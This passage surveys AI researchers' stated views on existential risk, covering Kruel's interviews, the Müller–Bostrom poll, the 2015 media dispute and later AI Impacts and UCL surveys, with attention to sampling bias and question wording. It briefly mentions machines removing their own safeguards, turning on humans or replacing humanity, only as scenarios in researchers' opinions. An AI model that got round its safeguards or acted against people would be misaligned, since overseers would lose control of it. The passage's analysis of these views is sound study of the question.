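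Alan Bundy of Edinburgh preferred to challenge the assumptions behind Kruel's questions. He later argued in print that people should worry about machines that are too dumb, not too smart. Peter Bentley had told Kruel much the same thing.

A few interviewees were at least as pessimistic as Omohundro. Michael Dyer, who worked on language, was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. Donald Loveland, a specialist in automated proof, thought there was a 95% chance that artificial minds would eventually replace humanity, though not this century. Kevin Korb of Monash University expected well-behaved machines but called research on the risks the key issue in the ethics of AI. He wrote that AI research might have to stop without a good case for safety.

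Nilsson, who thought extinction very unlikely, clearly knew Omohundro's argument, because he recommended one of Omohundro's articles to Kruel. Many of the others gave no sign of knowing it. Familiarity with the argument may not have changed much since. In a survey published in 2025, only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea that very different goals lead to the same drives. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such concepts.

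### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked people to assume that such machines would exist and to give probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (defined as an "existential catastrophe").

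| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
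| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figures don't represent the field, because about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended the conferences on philosophy and general AI, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organize or host. One of those conferences was specifically about the risks of general AI. The most-cited authors are a better guide to established opinion. They were much less pessimistic, but still gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

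Even that figure is shaky, because 71 of the 100 authors didn't reply. The average for all 100 would have been about 2% if those 71 had answered zero, and about 19% if they had been as worried as the people at the Oxford conferences. The invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers", which could have attracted worried researchers or put off sceptical ones. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether those who didn't reply held different views.

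The risk figures are also means. If nine researchers say 2% and a tenth says 70%, the mean is 8.8%, although nearly all of them think the danger is small. With 29 replies, two or three very worried people could account for most of the 8%.

The dates are less certain than they look, because Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who answered "never". Only 4% gave that answer to the 50% question, but 16.5% gave it to the 90% question. An earlier survey with a stricter question got very different answers. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". The difference from 2012 could be due to the wording, the audience or a real change of opinion, and nobody can separate these now.

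### The cost of speaking

Some researchers may have been more worried than they admitted. Stuart Russell said that senior colleagues were privately taking the risk seriously, but he named nobody and gave no number. He was also trying to persuade those colleagues, who may have agreed with him partly out of politeness. Andrew Davison openly worried about what his peers would think, which is better evidence, but it shows only how one researcher expected them to react.

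The refusals Kruel received are suggestive too. One expert wouldn't give a firm opinion in public but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming". Another said his employer's rules forbade him to take part, and a third wrote that he was a roboticist, not a futurist. None of them said they were worried, and they may have kept quiet because they had nothing useful to say or thought the subject was silly.

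Researchers had a professional reason to avoid dramatic forecasts. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". In his view, the field had lost its funding because people promised too much, and a colleague who predicted superintelligence, even as a warning, would have sounded much like them.

But sceptics could face criticism too, at least on LessWrong. After reading the comments on the interviews, one of Kruel's experts wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another reader asked for fewer negative comments in future. Experts who saw such comments may have been less willing to explain why they weren't worried.

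One way to look for hidden concern is to compare named answers with anonymous ones. Kruel's interviewees answered under their own names, and most of those from outside general AI who gave a number put the chance of extinction at 1% or less. Müller and Bostrom promised to publish answers anonymously, and the most-cited authors in their survey gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. The difference fits the idea that researchers held back in public, but only loosely, because the two groups were different people, an existential catastrophe need not mean extinction, and a few high answers can raise a mean.

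### The argument over "real" AI researchers

In early 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all expressed alarm, several journalists replied that people who actually built AI knew better. Popular Science reported that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence arriving unnoticed. Fusion, a news site, published a similar article about Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.

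That May the writer Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, made the same case in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He quoted four experts. Oren Etzioni said that intelligence doesn't bring free will. Ng said that hardly anyone he talked to thought the field was on a path to sentience. Michael Littman, whom Kruel had also interviewed, said that computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" was unrealistic. LeCun observed that most people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, which doesn't answer the question.

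Naam added that nobody would buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions or might ask for a raise. He was probably right about customers, but a car could pursue a badly chosen goal without having any opinions. None of the four quotations deals with that possibility either. Littman mentioned real dangers, such as trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations. His own department's report of his appearance in the article, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015), left these out and repeated only the line about computers waking up.

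Scott Alexander replied within days with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He listed only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and respected scientists at large companies. Each had to work on AI and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". He named ten living researchers, including Russell, Legg and Richard Sutton, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

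The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher took the subject seriously. It can't show how many did, because Alexander looked only for people on one side, just as Naam had on the other. Because of the words "and/or", the list also includes people who expected superhuman machines without fearing them. At least one of the ten, Hans Moravec, was delighted by the prospect.

Alexander himself thought that duelling lists gave the wrong impression because the two sides mostly agreed, and he had some good evidence. When asked to clarify his views, LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz, whom journalists often quoted as a voice of calm, told National Public Radio that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort. Alexander also pointed out that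 Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who were both worried, expected human-level AI later than the researchers in the 2012–2013 survey did. He concluded that people disagreed about when to start preparing for human-level AI, not about when it would arrive.

A larger survey supported him the following year. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander discussed the results on his blog, Slate Star Codex. When shown a version of Russell's argument, 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems. Most respondents therefore accepted that there was something to worry about but saw little urgency. The disagreement over urgency was still large, because if Russell was right that the work would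 take decades, putting it off could be as dangerous as never doing it.

In the same survey, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace's team asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2062. They asked others nearly the same question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the even-odds date was 2139.

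### Later surveys

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The team asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The result depends on who is asked, since the same paper reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among people who came to a public event at Harvard about the danger.

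In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that worried researchers did not produce the 5% median. Her team invited everyone they could reach who had published in six leading venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and about 15% took part. Those who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is strong evidence that campaigners didn't cause the result, but it also means that many of the answers were quick guesses. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, said he didn't think most respondents had done a careful risk analysis.

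*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey. The team, at University College London, questioned more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and published this analysis in March 2026. They asked "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, wrote that the answers told "a very different story" from the headlines about a threat to human existence. Grace, of AI Impacts, objects that only 4% of the people contacted took part, although she was defending her own survey against a rival.

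The two results can both be true, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about harm that AI is already doing. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.
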